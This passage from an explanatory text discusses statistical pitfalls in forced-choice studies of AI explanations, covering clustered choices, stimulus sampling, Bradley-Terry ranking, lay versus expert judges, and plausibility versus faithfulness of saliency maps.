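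The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this dependence as the correlation between two choices by the same person. With $m$ choices per person, the variance of the win rate is multiplied by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, and the 1,200 choices give about as much information as 414 independent ones. The z value falls from 3.5 to 2.0, and the confidence interval starts just above 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%, the team would have needed about 114 people instead of 60.

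The value 0.1 is an assumption, but not an unreasonably high one. It means that participants' individual rates of choosing A have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of the rates fall between 39% and 71%. Good estimates from other work are hard to find. Developers who train chatbots on human comparisons of answers have a similar problem with groups of raters who work under the same conditions, and according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), nobody has directly measured the correlation among those raters. The bird team can, however, estimate $\rho$ from its own data.

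Readers can't always tell which unit a published analysis used. Rashid and colleagues describe their 80 rankings as independent, although only 20 people made them. They applied a Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks of several methods differ by more than would be expected by chance. With the average ranks they report, 80 independent rankings would give a test statistic of about 51, but they report 19.56. They probably ran the test on fewer units, perhaps one summary per person, which would be more cautious than their description suggests.

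### The photographs are a sample too

If A won on only 12 of the 20 photographs, the same clicks that gave one in 2,000 would give almost no evidence under a sign test. This test treats each photograph as one coin toss, and 20 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 about half the time ($p \approx 0.5$). The test is blunt, because it counts a photograph that A won by 58 to 2 the same as one it won by 31 to 29.

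The team wants to compare A and B on bird photographs in general, so it has to treat the 20 photographs as a sample from a larger population, just as it does the people. The person-level analysis would be enough if the team only wanted to know what other people would choose for these 20 photographs.

Psychologists have known about this mistake since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark named it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells the thought experiment Clark used. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests people on them, and finds a significantly higher average for the nouns. A second experimenter does the same with different nouns and verbs and finds a significantly higher average for the verbs. Each result may hold up with any number of new participants, as long as they see the same words.

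The materials can matter a great deal in a forced-choice study of explanations, as *Concept Induction using LLMs* (Barua, Widmer and Hitzler, 2024) shows. Crowd workers saw two groups of photographs, such as bakeries and apartment buildings, and two lists of seven concepts. They picked the list that better described what the first group had and the second lacked. Some lists came from people, some from the language model GPT-4, and some from ECII, an older program that reasons over a hierarchy of Wikipedia categories. The study had 45 pairs of groups, and the analysis included 265 participants.

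GPT-4's lists beat ECII's in 2,514 of 3,975 choices, or 63%. If those choices were independent, the z-score would be nearly 17. But the results varied widely across the 45 pairs of groups. GPT-4 won by 88 to 2 on creeks versus basements and lost by 79 to 11 on hotel rooms versus cockpits. In total, it lost on 12 pairs and tied on two. A sign test on the 43 pairs that did not tie gives a p-value of about 0.005, so GPT-4's lead is still statistically significant, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the number of choices suggests.

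An earlier study used the same photographs and the same lists from people and ECII. People's lists beat ECII's 87% of the time in that study and 83% in the new one. The replication is good evidence that new participants would choose much the same way, but neither study tested whether the result holds for other photographs.

Adding participants does little about this. When every photograph appears equally often, the variance of the win rate is roughly

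$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{\text{number of people}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{photos}}}{\text{number of photos}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{\text{number of choices}}$$

and more people shrink only the first and last terms. Suppose that the preference for A varies as much between photographs as between people, with a correlation of 0.1 for each. An observed win rate of 55% would then be worth the following:

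| Design | Choices | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people, the same 20 photographs | 1,200 | 4.3 points | 1.2 |
| 600 people, the same 20 photographs | 12,000 | 3.6 points | 1.4 |
| 60 people, 20 photographs each from a pool of 200 | 1,200 | 2.7 points | 1.9 |

Recruiting ten times as many people barely helps, while using a larger pool of photographs helps a good deal and requires no extra clicks. Careless analysis would also be most misleading for the design with more people, because a test that treats its 12,000 choices as independent would give a z of 11.

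Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found the same pattern in simulated brain-imaging experiments. Allowing for moderate variation between stimuli shrank the standardised effect by 17% on average with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, but by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. The bird study, with 60 people and 20 photographs, is close to the second case. Westfall and colleagues add that under realistic conditions, ignoring variation between stimuli can produce false positives more than half the time.

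The bird study also has only one classifier and one task, so no analysis of its choices can estimate how the preference would vary across tasks. Published win rates sometimes reverse from one task to another.

### One model for both samples

The design effect deals with people and the sign test with photographs. A mixed-effects model handles both at once, and *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommends it as the general remedy. For a forced choice, the model can be written as

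$$\log\frac{P(\text{person } i \text{ picks A on photo } j)}{P(\text{person } i \text{ picks B on photo } j)} = \beta + u_i + v_j$$

Here $\beta$ is the overall preference for A, which is zero if there is none. The term $u_i$ is how much more person $i$ leans towards A than people usually do, and $v_j$ is the equivalent for photograph $j$. The model assumes that both come from normal distributions centred on zero, and it estimates their widths. The wider these distributions are, the less the team can infer from 60 people and 20 photographs about other people and photographs, and the wider the interval around $\beta$. The team can add a term for the side of the screen on which A appeared.

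The statistical method can change the conclusion. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students made forced choices between short stories by two language models. In one comparison, the newer model, GPT-5, won 60% of 140 choices. A simple binomial interval runs from about 52% to 68%, which would make the preference significant. The researchers used a mixed-effects model with terms for the reader and the pair of stories, and their interval runs from 43% to 78%, which includes 50%. Their interval is wide because there were only seven readers and 20 pairs of stories.

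A mixed model's estimate can also differ from the raw share of choices. It describes a typical person looking at a typical photograph, and when the model uses the log-odds scale, this estimate is usually further from 50% than the average over everybody. That is probably why Rossberg and colleagues' estimate for the telephone customers was 64.5%, while the raw share was about 62%. Both figures are valid, but readers comparing studies should check which one each paper gives.

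Some researchers instead use a bootstrap, drawing many new datasets at random from their own data to see how much the result changes. The answer depends on what they draw. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for generated video, resampled 2,696 single votes that came from only seven annotators, so its intervals show how the ranking might change if the same seven people voted again. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), an audit of shopping recommendations, resampled whole prompts, each with all of its observations, and obtained noticeably wider intervals than a formula that treated the observations as independent. The bird team would have to resample whole people and whole photographs.

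### Putting several methods on one scale

With three or more methods, the experimenter has a win rate for every pair and usually wants a single ranking. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. One way to derive it is from an assumption about odds. If A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, the odds of A over B are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Assume that odds multiply along a chain, so that the odds of A over C are the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Then pick any method as a reference, give it a strength $\lambda$ of 1, and let the strength of every other method be its odds against the reference. The odds of method $i$ over method $j$ must then be $\lambda_i/\lambda_j$, and so

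$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}, \qquad \theta = \ln\lambda$$

If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds of A over C are $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$, and A should beat C in $2.25/3.25$, or about 69%, of comparisons.

Only differences between the scores $\theta$ affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every score would not change them. The analyst therefore has to choose a reference point for the scale. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero, while Barua and colleagues set ECII's score to zero and measured the others relative to it. Software then finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

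Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927, from a psychological starting point. Each time a person looks at an explanation, it gives an impression of quality that varies around some average, and the person picks whichever explanation makes the better impression at that moment. If the variation is normal, with the same spread $\sigma$ for every method, and the impressions are independent,

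$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is a method's average impression and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two steps of 60% again predict about 69%. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recall a conference visitor asking why anyone would choose Bradley-Terry over Thurstone, and their paper collects many separate justifications for it by way of an answer. For a study of explanations, the choice between the two will rarely matter.

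Both models make predictions that the data can contradict. In Barua and colleagues' study, people's lists beat GPT-4's 69% of the time, and GPT-4's beat ECII's 63% of the time. From these two rates, Bradley-Terry predicts that people's lists would beat ECII's about 80% of the time. The observed rate was 83%, so the three kinds of explanation fit reasonably well on one scale.

A common scale also reduces the number of comparisons needed. Deng and colleagues ranked 864 images, which form 372,816 possible pairs, but collected only 34,608 votes. They used a related technique called Rank Centrality to turn the votes into a full ranking, and ran a simulation to check that they had enough votes.

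### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose method A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. If each pair has the same number of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three methods the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that people had no preferences, although every pair had a clear winner.

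Unequal numbers of comparisons per pair are worse, because they produce a ranking that looks meaningful. If participants compare A and B 300 times and the other pairs 100 times each, with the same 60% rates, A wins 220 of its 400 comparisons (55%), C wins 100 of 200 (50%), and B wins 180 of 400 (45%). The model ranks A first, C second and B third. This order contradicts two of the three direct comparisons, and it arises only because the experimenter showed A and B together more often.

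Cycles can appear even when every participant is consistent. If a third of participants rank the methods A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Cycles can also appear when people judge one pair of maps by sharpness and another by the marked region.

Cycles may be uncommon with so few methods. In Barua and colleagues' study, the total votes contain no cycle for any of the 45 pairs of photograph groups. That includes poolrooms versus driveways, where the usual order was completely reversed and people's own lists came last. But a ranking alone can't show whether there was a cycle, so a paper should also print the win rate for each pair of methods.

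### Ties

A plain forced choice never records a tie in a single answer, though the total for a photograph can still come out even. When a study does allow "no difference", the analyst can model those answers instead of dropping or splitting them. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training language models with ties in the preference data, builds on a 1967 extension of Bradley-Terry by Rao and Kupper. In their version, a method wins only if its advantage exceeds a threshold:

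$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \nu\lambda_j}, \qquad \nu \geq 1$$

The probability of a tie is 1 minus the two methods' chances of winning. If the methods are equally strong and $\nu = 1.5$, each wins 40% of the time and 20% of answers are ties. At $\nu = 1$, there are no ties and the model reduces to the ordinary one.

Some designs leave certain pairs undecided without calling them ties. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants saw four heatmaps for an image and picked the best one or two. Picking two maps ranks both above the other two, which settles four of the six pairs, while picking one settles only three. First-choice percentages from such a study can add up to more than 100 and aren't comparable with the win rates of a two-way forced choice.

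### Many tests and little agreement

Comparing four methods in pairs takes six tests. If the methods did not really differ and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be about 26%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the level by the number of tests, so each pair would need a p-value below 0.0083. Barua and colleagues used Tukey's procedure, which is less strict and designed for comparing every pair of averages, and all three of their differences remained significant.

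Splitting the data has the same effect as adding methods. The students in the story study answered six questions about each pair, for three matchups of models, which makes 18 intervals. Five of these exclude 50%, when about one would be expected to do so by chance. But the researchers say they did not adjust the intervals for the number of tests, and one of the five starts at 50.1%, so any correction would widen it to include 50%.

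Many papers also report how often participants agreed. Raw agreement is misleadingly high, because two people choosing at random between two options agree half the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this and, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators in *WorldJen* agreed on 66.9% of comparisons, but alpha was only 0.273. In the story study, alpha was 0.070.

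How often participants agree is separate from whether their overall preference is statistically significant. If every participant in the bird study chose A with 55% probability on every photograph, two participants would agree only 50.5% of the time, yet the preference would still be highly significant in a large enough study. Conversely, if everyone chose A on the same ten photographs and B on the other ten, agreement would be perfect and the win rate exactly 50%. Low agreement may mean that people were careless, that the explanations hardly differed, or that people wanted different things. In the story study, the researchers checked for carelessness and concluded that readers had probably weighted qualities differently.

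### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate only measures a method against the alternatives in the experiment, so a method can win every comparison and still be bad. Suh and colleagues found that many of the few papers with human studies had compared the new method with a plainly inferior baseline, such as an explanation with grammatical errors. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because it only makes the win over a poor baseline more certain. Letting people say that both options are good or both are bad can help. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compared synthetic voices in Indian languages, let listeners answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad". In a forced choice, listeners with either opinion would have had to vote for one of the voices.

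The win rate also doesn't measure how much more useful the winner is. Neither do Bradley-Terry scores, which are on a continuous scale but measure how consistently people chose one explanation over another. In Barua and colleagues' study, people's lists scored 4.46 above ECII's for creeks versus basements and 2.24 above for buses versus forests. The larger gap means that fewer participants chose ECII's list for creeks versus basements, not that people's lists were twice as good there. A large benefit would produce a low score if half of the participants overlooked it.

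The average can also hide opposite tastes. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) distinguishes individual from population preferences by giving each annotator a personal probability of preferring one option and defining the population's preference as the average of these probabilities. A win rate of 55% for A could mean that all 60 participants lean slightly towards A, or that 33 always choose A and 27 always choose B. In the second case, it might make sense to offer both kinds of map. In the story study, the newer "reasoning" models won 55% of the choices overall, but the rate for individual readers ranged from 37% to 80%.

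The bird team can tell these cases apart by counting how often each person chose A. If everyone had the same 55% chance of choosing A on each trial, nearly all of the 60 counts would fall between 7 and 15 out of 20. With two opposed groups, the counts would cluster at 0 and 20. This check depends on many choices from each person. If 1,200 people had made one choice each, the choices would be independent and the simple binomial test would be much easier to defend. But nobody could tell whether people shared a mild preference or had strong, opposing ones.

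## Why can people without expertise act as judges?

The 60 people in the bird study have no training in ornithology or machine learning, but the team still wants to treat their choices as evidence about explanations. The case for doing so comes mainly from Doshi-Velez and Kim. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- Experts are scarce, and their time is expensive.
- Some qualities of an explanation, such as its legibility, its length and how much the reader has to remember, depend on abilities that most people share.
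- Participants judge the explanation and not the prediction, so they don't need to know the right answer.
- Lay participants can therefore measure these qualities, and researchers can afford many more of them.

Doshi-Velez and Kim explicitly state the points about cost and correctness. They imply the claim about shared abilities when they advise using such studies for "more general notions of the quality of an explanation".

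### The shortage of experts

Recent medical studies have used few expert judges, which is consistent with the point about cost. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) had three dermatologists review six reports each. In *CHiRPE* (2026), a study of software that analyses clinical text, five clinicians rated the explanations. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), which concerns health risks in pregnancy in Bangladesh, had 14 health professionals judge three cases each, and all of them had less than five years of experience.

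Such small panels limit what a forced-choice study can find. Suppose again that two choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. With three experts, differences between people alone give the win rate a standard error of about 9 percentage points, however many images each expert judges. With 60 lay participants, the standard error from this source is about 2 points.

Experts also have personal habits that a small panel can't average out. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four hospital specialists, each with at least ten years of experience, compared 50 pairs of explanations to check a language model's earlier judgments of the same pairs. Agreement on individual pairs depended largely on personal style, such as how readily each specialist called a tie, so the researchers relied mainly on the overall preferences.

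Cost is a good reason to want lay judges, but a large sample doesn't help if its members can't see the difference that matters.

### Legibility, length and memory

The best evidence for shared abilities comes from tasks in which nobody has an advantage. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan and colleagues, 2018) used recommendations for fictional aliens, so prior knowledge helped little. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that that study's 100 participants took longer and were less satisfied when explanations were longer, repeated variables, or contained more "cognitive chunks", the units that a reader handles as single items.

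Lay people also seem fairly interchangeable. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) reports an online study in which participants checked a classifier of toxic comments. The researchers looked at gender, age, previous experience and personality, and concluded that lay users may be more alike than different. They suggest that designers focus on bigger differences between larger groups of users. The difference between lay people and experts is an obvious example.

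Experts seem to perform much like other people outside their own field. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) cites research in which fingerprint specialists were faster and more accurate than novices with fingerprints, but performed like novices with inverted faces. Within their field, experts group information into larger units, as chess masters do with the pieces on a board.

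This is a problem for the premise, because even length and memory load then depend on the reader. Suppose explanation A of a patient's risk score cites high creatinine, high urea, high potassium and a low filtration rate, while explanation B cites age, blood pressure and a recent fall. A lay participant has to remember four unfamiliar terms for A and three familiar ones for B, and will probably find B easier. A kidney specialist can read all of A as one item, failing kidneys, and may find A simpler. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly suggest that domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one.

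Several medical studies fit this suggestion. Clinicians in *CHiRPE* rated seven ways of presenting SHAP scores, on a scale of 1 to 7, for how well each matched the way they understand symptoms. Heatmaps over word fragments averaged 2.4, bar charts of whole symptoms 4.2, a written narrative 5.8, and a graph with a narrative 6.0. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 33 physicians rated a box drawn on the image plus a written report above the other explanations, even for speed. The health professionals in *Bridging the Trust Gap* preferred a combined explanation in 30 of 42 responses.

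None of these studies showed the same explanations to lay people, who might also prefer a narrative to coloured fragments of words. Directly comparing the preferences of lay people and clinicians would be more informative than surveying clinicians again.

### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

Professionals and the public differ in much more than knowledge, which complicates comparisons between them. Ford and Keane avoided this problem by using the same people as experts and as novices. They recruited 96 native English speakers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Everyone judged a neural network's classifications of ordinary handwritten digits, which they had read since childhood, and of digits in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to them.

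Before each set, participants saw a typical image of every digit. Each trial then showed an image, the network's label, and three similar training images as the explanation. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the label was correct and how helpful the explanation was.

| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels that participants accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels that participants recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
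| Average helpfulness of explanations for correct labels | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Average helpfulness of explanations for wrong labels | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Average time on correct labels | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Average time on wrong labels | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

The percentages appear to leave out participants who chose the midpoint of the scale. If so, most people who took a side on a wrong Kannada label accepted it. They spent no longer on these labels than on the familiar errors, so they don't seem to have noticed they needed more time.

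Each set in the study contained only nine errors, and errors made up 43% of the trials, although the network was wrong only about 4% of the time. Ford and Keane conclude that the explanations did not help people find errors in the unfamiliar set, but nobody judged the labels without explanations, so the design can't show this. Participants also rated explanations one at a time and never chose between two.

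Still, the difference between 77% and 43% is large, and it came from the same people's domain knowledge. For most adults, a photograph of an airplane or a short film review is like the familiar digits, so lay participants can judge explanations of either. A chest X-ray is more like the Kannada digits, because most adults don't know how to read one.

In the bird study, only some judgments require expertise. Nearly everyone can see whether a map marks the bird or the background, but fewer people know that a male scarlet tanager has black wings, which distinguish it from a cardinal. If one map neatly covers the red body and another marks the wings, lay participants may well choose the first, while a birdwatcher would see that the second is more useful for telling the two species apart.

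Teaching participants about tanagers first would help, but it could also bias their answers. When La Rosa and Gilpin designed their study of neuron explanations, they considered recruiting only people who understood logical formulas and knew the underlying tasks well. They also considered giving non-experts example ratings, but feared that the necessary detail would bias the answers. Researchers in their field might find even the final instructions too detailed or guided. If a lay participant needs a page of instructions to see why the wings matter, the choice may reflect the instructions more than the map.

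### Judging the explanation apart from the prediction

To compare explanations without knowing the right answer, lay participants must judge each explanation separately from the label. It is not clear that people can do this.

Ford and Keane's participants rated explanations for wrong labels as less helpful, by 1.28 points for familiar digits and 0.66 for Kannada digits, although the same method had produced all the explanations. Ford and Keane suspect that people call an explanation helpful when they can easily see that the label is right. The explanations for errors may also really have been worse, because the similar images for a mislabelled digit may resemble it less. The ratings can't separate these possibilities. The gap may be smaller for Kannada digits only because lay judges overlooked many of the errors, so it doesn't establish that they have the advantage of being less influenced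 by correctness.

An expert can also notice when an explanation makes no medical sense. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) reports 32 clinicians' opinions of explanations for predictions made from patient notes. One method highlighted words according to the model's attention, an internal weighting of the text, and 21 of the clinicians mentioned that its highlights had little relevance to the outcome. Lay readers could hardly have made this complaint. As with the airplane and the sky, though, the highlights may have accurately shown a fault in the model.

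Some questions make no sense for lay participants. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), specialists were asked whether they would use explanations like the generated ones to justify a diagnosis, such as a type of epileptic seizure, to a colleague, and in most cases they said they would not.

But expertise does not guarantee that a judge will notice errors. Wagner and Schlippe also showed physicians false AI diagnoses, and across all the explanation methods, 50% of participants trusted the diagnoses. A study that replaced its lay participants with physicians would still need to check what the physicians notice.

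### People who know how AI works

Knowledge of machine learning, as distinct from knowledge of medicine or birds, can also change which explanations people prefer. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared 96 students in a university AI course with 83 Mechanical Turk workers. Both groups saw the same explanations, so the study is close to a direct comparison of lay and trained preferences.

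Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing boulders and lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in the text they displayed. One gave reasons in full sentences, another announced its move, as in "I will move right", and the third displayed unlabelled numbers. These were its estimates of how good each possible move was. Participants ranked the robots on five questions, without ties. Preferences in pairwise tests that reached statistical significance were as follows:

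| Pair | AI students preferred | Crowd workers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons or announced moves | Reasons on all five questions | Reasons on friendliness only |
| Reasons or numbers | Reasons on all five | Reasons on all except intelligence |
| Announced moves or numbers | Announced moves on understandability and friendliness, numbers on intelligence | Announced moves on all except intelligence |

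Reasons came first overall, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how they ranked them. Either group would have been enough to identify the overall winner. The rest of the order depended much more on who was judging. On understandability, the students' odds of giving the numbers a higher rank were almost nine times the crowd workers' odds. When asked which robot inspired more confidence, the crowd workers preferred announced moves to numbers, while the students showed no clear preference.

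The students weren't better judges of the numbers than the crowd workers. Many students thought they could use the numbers to find faults in the robot, even when they didn't know what the numbers meant. Some crowd workers thought the robot was intelligent because they couldn't understand its numbers. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, for different reasons.

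The researchers made the two groups' knowledge as different as they could. Everyone took a test on computing and AI, rated their own knowledge, and said whether they had taken an AI class. Crowd workers could take part only if they reported no knowledge of programming or AI. The groups were similar in age and education, but one came from a single university course and the other from an online marketplace, so knowledge of AI may not account for all the difference between them. Many real users would also fall between the two groups in knowledge.

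Experts and lay people may also want different things from the same explanation. *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024) found that lay people treated explanations as a source of knowledge, often their only way to understand the model's output. Experts compared the explanations with what they already knew and criticised the model where it did not fit real cases. The two groups might therefore pick the same explanation in a forced choice for different reasons.

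### An analogy from image generation

*PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favourable picture of lay judges, although it studied generated images, not explanations of a model. It tested a system that learns a user's taste from images the user has liked or disliked. Judges saw pairs of new images from different systems and picked the one that better suited the user's taste. The researchers ran the comparison with 15 people experienced in visual design, and again with 50 people from Prolific, who made 900 comparisons.

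Both the experts and the crowd preferred PrefGen to all six rival systems, but the size of the crowd's margins would have been a poor guide to the experts'. PrefGen's win rates were above 63% with the experts and between 79% and 97% with the crowd.

Mo and colleagues say that crowd participants rely more than experts on surface cues such as colour, and judge quickly from first impressions. This may be why the crowd's margins were larger, but the study didn't test it. If so, the agreement between the two groups depended on PrefGen's images being better both on the surface and on closer inspection. Lay and expert judges could disagree about which explanation is better when a crisp map marks the wrong region.

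### Careless workers and automated answers

Lay participants can judge legibility only if they read the explanations. Forced-choice questions have no right answers to reward, so researchers pay participants for finishing, and those who click fastest earn the most per hour. Ehsan and colleagues paid $10 for about half an hour and required a written reason for each ranking. Both measures probably discourage careless clicking, although the researchers didn't compare them with lower pay or no written reasons.

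Random clicking makes a real preference look weaker. If a share $q$ of participants click at random and the others choose A with probability $p$, the expected win rate is

$$(1-q)\,p + \frac{q}{2}$$

If attentive participants choose method A 60% of the time and 30% of participants click at random, A will win about 57% of choices. Its lead over an even split shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7, so the study needs about twice as many choices to detect it. Many random clickers can hide a preference, but they don't systematically favour either method.

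Answers from language models are a more serious threat, because a model may have a consistent preference. Suppose that people are evenly split between A and B, but six of the 60 participants in the bird study are AI programs that always choose A. The programs contribute 120 choices for A, and the other 54 participants contribute about 540. The total is about 660 of 1,200, which matches the result that the bird team interpreted as a possible human preference.

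Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers in their study had used a language model to write summaries. People gain little by consulting a language model before a single click. They are more likely to use one if researchers also ask them to explain in writing why one map is clearer, even though the researchers may have added that question to make them think.

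Programs that complete a whole study without a person are harder to stop. Sean Westwood reported in 2025 that an AI system he had built to answer surveys passed nearly all standard attention checks. An instruction to choose the map on the left, which catches distracted people, would not stop such a program. The bird team could look for participants who chose the same method all 20 times, but a program that chose A 80% of the time would be much harder to spot. Recruiting from a pool of people who have proved their identity is probably a better safeguard than adding another attention check.

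### Lay people as the intended users

Lay people are the right judges when they are an explanation's intended users. Explanations for consumers, such as those in a photo app or a bank's letter refusing a loan, are mostly meant for lay people, so a panel of experts would be the wrong sample. Critics of lay judges often treat "not an expert" and "not the intended user" as the same objection, which is ljustified for tools that support professionals such as radiologists or fraud analysts. Ehsan and colleagues chose crowd workers as potential users of AI systems and students as potential developers. They warn that developers tend to design explanations for people like themselves.

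Experts can also be poor at predicting what users like. In another part of the PrefGen research, ten experts saw images that a real person had liked or disliked, then guessed which of two new images that person preferred. They were right 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With simulated users, whose tastes followed a fixed list of attributes, they were right 98.7% of the time. The low score for real users is partly because real tastes are less consistent than simulated ones. Still, it suggests that a few designers can't stand in for the people who will use a product.

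Even "clinician" may describe the intended user too broadly. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from AI explanations, while experienced ones did not benefit significantly. A panel of senior specialists could therefore misjudge an explanation meant for junior doctors.

The bird team has to decide who its explanations are for. If the classifier goes into a free app for people on country walks, the 60 participants are reasonable stand-ins for its users, and it doesn't matter much that they overlook the tanager's wings. If ornithologists will use it to count species, the team needs at least some judges who know why the wings matter.

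## What does a preference for an explanation measure?

An ornithologist knows why a tanager's wings matter for identifying it, but can't tell from a photograph whether the classifier used them. An explanation map that marks the wings may convince the expert even if it is wrong about the classifier. Recruiting judges with more expertise therefore doesn't establish what their choices measure.

A forced choice between explanations measures their plausibility, meaning how convincing they seem. It is evidence of how faithful they are to the model, or of how well people understand the model, only if these correlate with plausibility, and often they don't. Experimenters usually test understanding with simulation tasks, in which people predict the model's output, reasoning that someone who has grasped the model's rules can do this.

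### A husky in the snow

A classifier trained to tell huskies from wolves might learn to call either animal a husky when it is in snow, because the huskies in its training photographs stood in snow and the wolves on grass. Given a new photograph of a husky in snow, it would correctly answer "husky". A participant would then have to choose between two saliency maps for this answer, one that colours the dog and one that colours the snow.

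| | Map of the dog | Map of the snow |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | High, because people recognise a husky by its face and coat | Low, because snow is not part of a husky |
| Faithfulness | Low | High |
| What a reader would expect for a wolf in snow | "Wolf", which is wrong | "Husky", which is right |
| What a reader would expect for a husky on grass | "Husky", which is wrong | "Wolf", which is right |

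Most people would probably choose the dog, because that is where they would look. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, call this habit explanation confirmation bias. They noticed it in themselves while checking computer-generated highlights for their experiment. They thought well of an explanation when it marked the words they would have marked, and felt frustrated when it didn't.

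More careful participants would not solve the problem. Suppose a second classifier recognises huskies by their faces and also labels this photograph "husky". The experimenter again shows one map of the dog and one of the snow, so participants see the same screen as before, but this time the dog map is the true one. Participants can't tell which classifier they are looking at, so they will choose the dog map equally often in both cases. Someone who has heard that classifiers take shortcuts might choose the snow map instead, and would then be wrong about the second classifier.

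Let $q$ be the share of participants who choose the dog map, and $\pi$ the share of classifiers that really use the dog. If one map in each pair is true and the other false, the share of choices that land on the true map is

$$\pi q + (1-\pi)(1-q)$$

With $q$ at 90%, this is 82% if nine in ten classifiers use the dog, 50% if half do, and 18% if one in ten does. The experimenter sees the same 90% preference in all three cases, and so learns nothing about $\pi$. People's preferences are decent evidence of faithfulness as long as models mostly work the way people expect, but people most need explanations when a model works differently from what they expect.

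Judges could do better with independent knowledge of the model. For example, they might have seen it label a wolf in snow as a husky, or they might have deliberately trained it on biased photographs. The usual forced-choice trial doesn't give them this knowledge.

### Predicting what the model will do

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested understanding with a real classifier that relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves. The Utility-K score comes from this experiment.

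The researchers collected data from 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk, each of whom completed three rounds. In each round, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, and most groups also saw a saliency map for each photograph. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs without maps. The classifier was wrong about half of the huskies and wolves, so participants who just named the animal would have scored no better than chance. A control group studied maps that were unrelated to the classifier and marked whatever stands out to the eye.

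Other participants did the same with two more classifiers. One sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people can't easily tell apart, and the other often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the overall scores for three of the six attribution methods and for the control maps. A score above 1 means people who trained with the maps predicted the classifier better than those who trained without maps.

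| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the last round on huskies and wolves, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84% of the classifier's answers, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. People can therefore learn from a saliency map that a classifier relies on the background, whether or not they think it should. None of the methods helped with the foxes.

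Colin and colleagues suspect that maps fail with the foxes because they only show which parts of an image the classifier used. Somebody who knows that it used the ears still doesn't know which ear shape means "kit fox". Consistent with this, the maps were less useful when the regions they marked looked alike in the two classes. A map that highlights a fox's ears could therefore be plausible and faithful, and still not help anyone predict the classifier's output.

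Faithfulness scores also predicted usefulness poorly. The researchers measured how far the classifier's score fell when they removed the pixels each method had marked as important. Methods that did well on this measure were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less so. With only six methods, that correlation could easily be due to chance.

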